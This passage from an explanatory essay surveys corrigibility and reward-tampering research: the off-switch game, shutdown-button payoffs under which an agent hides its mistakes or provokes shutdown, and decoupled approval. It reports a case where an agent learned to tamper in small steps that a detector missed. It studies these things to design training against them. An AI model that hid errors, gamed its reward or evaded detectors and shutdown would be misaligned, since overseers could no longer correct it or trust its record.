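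With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. It learned only three of them with TAMER, the ones that the trainer taught directly rather than by combining simpler behaviours. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, so the test doesn't show how well other people could train the robot.

An agent can also treat feedback as evidence about what people want, as the action-signalling dogs did. Ho and colleagues let one such dog consider 2,592 possible policies and another only 398, all based on each tile being good, bad or neutral in itself. People had more trouble teaching the second dog, because it first took praise to mean that the path was valuable. Feedback-conditional language models also use feedback as information, by learning which answers draw which comments.

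*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to an agent that knows its estimate of people's wishes may be wrong. A person reaching for the off switch is a sign that the agent's plan was bad, so the agent has a reason to let itself be switched off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in the agent's assumptions can remove that reason.

In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most anyone can gain in a game is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. When Carey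 assumes an agent that has a built-in rule to obey and cannot bypass the shutdown button, the person can get an average of 0.9.

An agent like this gets no reward from correction itself, but it would still have a reason to make an error deliberately if being corrected were an easier way to learn what somebody wants than asking.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action an agent takes from the action it learns about. At each step:

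1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out the first.
3. It asks the overseer how good the second would have been in the same situation.
4. The algorithm makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the answer.

Suppose the repair chatbot leaves out the valve 30% of the time. A reviewer gives a complete answer 1 point and an incomplete one 0.8, and each user complaint adds 0.3 to the next score the system records. In ordinary training, an incomplete answer draws a complaint and scores 1.1, while a complete answer scores 1. With decoupling, the user responds to one answer and the system scores a different one. Complaints then add 0.09 on average (30% of 0.3) to either kind of answer, so a complete answer averages 1.09 and an incomplete one 0.89.

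Uesato and colleagues tested the method on tampering, or changing the recorded score instead of earning it. Their agent collected apples in a simulated room. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's score, and the agent could push the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
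| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching from rewards to approval, which included setting the discount factor to zero, made the largest difference. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by at least half. The 6% in the last row is probably accidental, because that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks.

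Penalising detected tampering didn't stop it. The detector caught nearly all tampering by an agent trained without it. Once its output became part of the reward, the agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without setting off the detector. A developer who penalises a model whenever a classifier spots a provoked correction might similarly train the model to provoke corrections that the classifier misses.

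Decoupling works in theory if the agent's action adds the same amount to the score whichever action the overseer judges. It fails if an omission raises the score for omissions in particular, for instance by persuading a reviewer that nobody needs to hear about the valve. In these experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, which made it a better overseer than most people would be.

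The main drawback is that somebody has to judge actions that never happened. Users can't rate an answer they haven't seen, so the chatbot's developers would have to do without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and complaints, or at least find reviewers for the answers users didn't see. For a robot, the reviewer would have to imagine the result of a movement the robot never made.

### Paying an agent for being corrected

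An agent gains from provoking a correction only if it does better with the correction than without it, so designers could try to make it do equally well either way. Armstrong (2010) suggested this in *Utility indifference* for an AI watched by a person who holds a detonator and needs the AI not to interfere.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse an agent with a shutdown button, the bluntest form of correction. If p is the chance that somebody presses it, v the value of the task when nobody does, and c the payoff for shutting down after a press, the agent expects

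(1 − p) × v + p × c

Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 20%. The agent can hide its mistakes, which lowers the chance to zero, or misbehave openly, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces its reward by 1.

| Payoff for shutting down | Works as usual | Hides its mistakes | Misbehaves openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 18.9 |

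The agent does best by hiding its mistakes if shutdown has no payoff, and by getting itself shut down if the payoff is 20. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, a low enough payoff causes the first problem and a high enough payoff causes the second. They warn that an agent that can't press the button itself might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. The child who throws toys to bring a parent over behaves similarly, except that the agent in their model calculates the benefit.

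The suggested payoff is the most the agent could have got if nobody had pressed the button, which is 10 here. In this example, anything between 5 and about 10.14 would work, because manipulation reduces the agent's reward. If it reduced the reward by only 0.1, the range would shrink to between 9.5 and about 10.01. A more capable agent would probably lose less by manipulating, so the payoff would have to be more exact. The range also extends much further below 10 than above it.

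Carey found that even the right payoff can be fragile, because an agent that is indifferent to the button will avoid or provoke a press for a trivial gain. For example, it will avoid a press if it can use the button's parts for something else. In *Human Control* (2023), an agent with this kind of compensation acts as though no shutdown instruction could ever come, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

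*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deals with an agent that can influence the event its payoff depends on. In one example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. The robot starts giving wristbands to everyone, because giving one to a person who looks under age risks an average penalty of less than 0.01, and the robot can then earn a full point at the bar.

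One remedy is to base the robot's reward for drinks on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot can't change that by handing out more wristbands. Similarly, an agent's compensation could depend on whether a correction would have been necessary under a fixed, ordinary policy. The designer then needs to choose that policy and have a good enough model of the world to work out what would have happened under it.

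In model training, the compensation can also be a deduction. In the rescue example, the developer would subtract 0.255, the amount the agent gains when an error brings help. In the 20-step example, the developer would deduct for the steps remaining when an agent got itself stopped, which lowers the agent's return from −0.1 to −1.4. A penalty for takeovers is therefore a rough form of compensation, and it fails when it is much too large or too small.

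*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the opposite approach of making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. The paper argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious, and notes that an agent with access to its own off-switch would press it. This may be a good way to contain an agent, but it is a poor way to get a task done.

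### What carries over from the clinic

Functional communication training, in which a child learns to ask for attention, is somewhat like giving an agent its own button. If the agent in the rescue example could ask for help and get it as quickly as it does after an error, asking would also be worth 0.855, and even a tiny penalty for the error would make asking the better choice. But the agent would also ask for help with tasks it should practise alone.

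Differential reinforcement also applies to model training. A bonus for succeeding without help has to be large enough to compete with the rescue, just as praise had to compete with reprimands for Piazza's participant. In the rescue example, an unaided success would have to earn more than 1.425 points, rather than the current 1.

Giving a child attention on a schedule resembles decoupled approval, since in both cases the reward no longer depends on what the learner has just done. Simply adding scheduled messages to a chatbot's training would not work the same way. A child who has had plenty of attention may not want more, but if each message adds 0.3 to the chatbot's reward, a complaint still adds 0.3 after a hundred scheduled ones. Corrections at arbitrary moments would also mark good answers as wrong.

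Planned ignoring is the least useful treatment to copy literally, because a developer can remove the reward that comes with a correction and still give the correction. A parent can't do this because scolding a child also gives the child attention. The overseer can tell the chatbot about the valve, so the customer gets the right instructions, while the algorithm gives the omission a low score.

Ignoring errors can even reward them. Suppose four answers all leave out the valve. The reviewer gives three of them −1 and ignores the fourth, which the system records as 0. The average is −0.75, so the ignored answer has an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more likely. In COACH, ignoring an error leaves its probability unchanged. Ignoring works in the clinic partly because the child usually knows another way to behave, whereas a model may have no way other than feedback to learn what it got wrong. Some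 errors are also too dangerous to ignore, such as steering a car toward the edge of the road.

The table compares the designs by the ways a correction can strengthen an error, and includes a row for loops of praise. It assumes that overseers who give approval or feedback don't count their own help when they judge. Unless developers add a fixed standard like the one in *CoRPO*, only COACH prevents a mildly corrected answer from being reinforced merely because the other answers were worse.

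| Route | Potential-based shaping | Myopic training with approval | COACH | Decoupled approval | Exact compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Open | Closed | Open if praise for the recovery reaches the error | Closed | Closed |
| Loops of praise | Closed | Closed | Closed if feedback stays with the action it judges | Closed | Open |
| Least bad answer | Open | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
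| Activity count | Open if the count is the main reward | Closed if approval comes before the reply | Closed | Closed if a reply adds equally to every score | Closed |
| Escape from penalties | Open | Closed | Closed if feedback stays with the action it judges | Closed | Closed |
| Surprise or influence | Closed if the bonus follows the formula | Open if the bonus comes at once | Closed | Closed if the bonus adds equally to every score | Closed if it covers the bonus |
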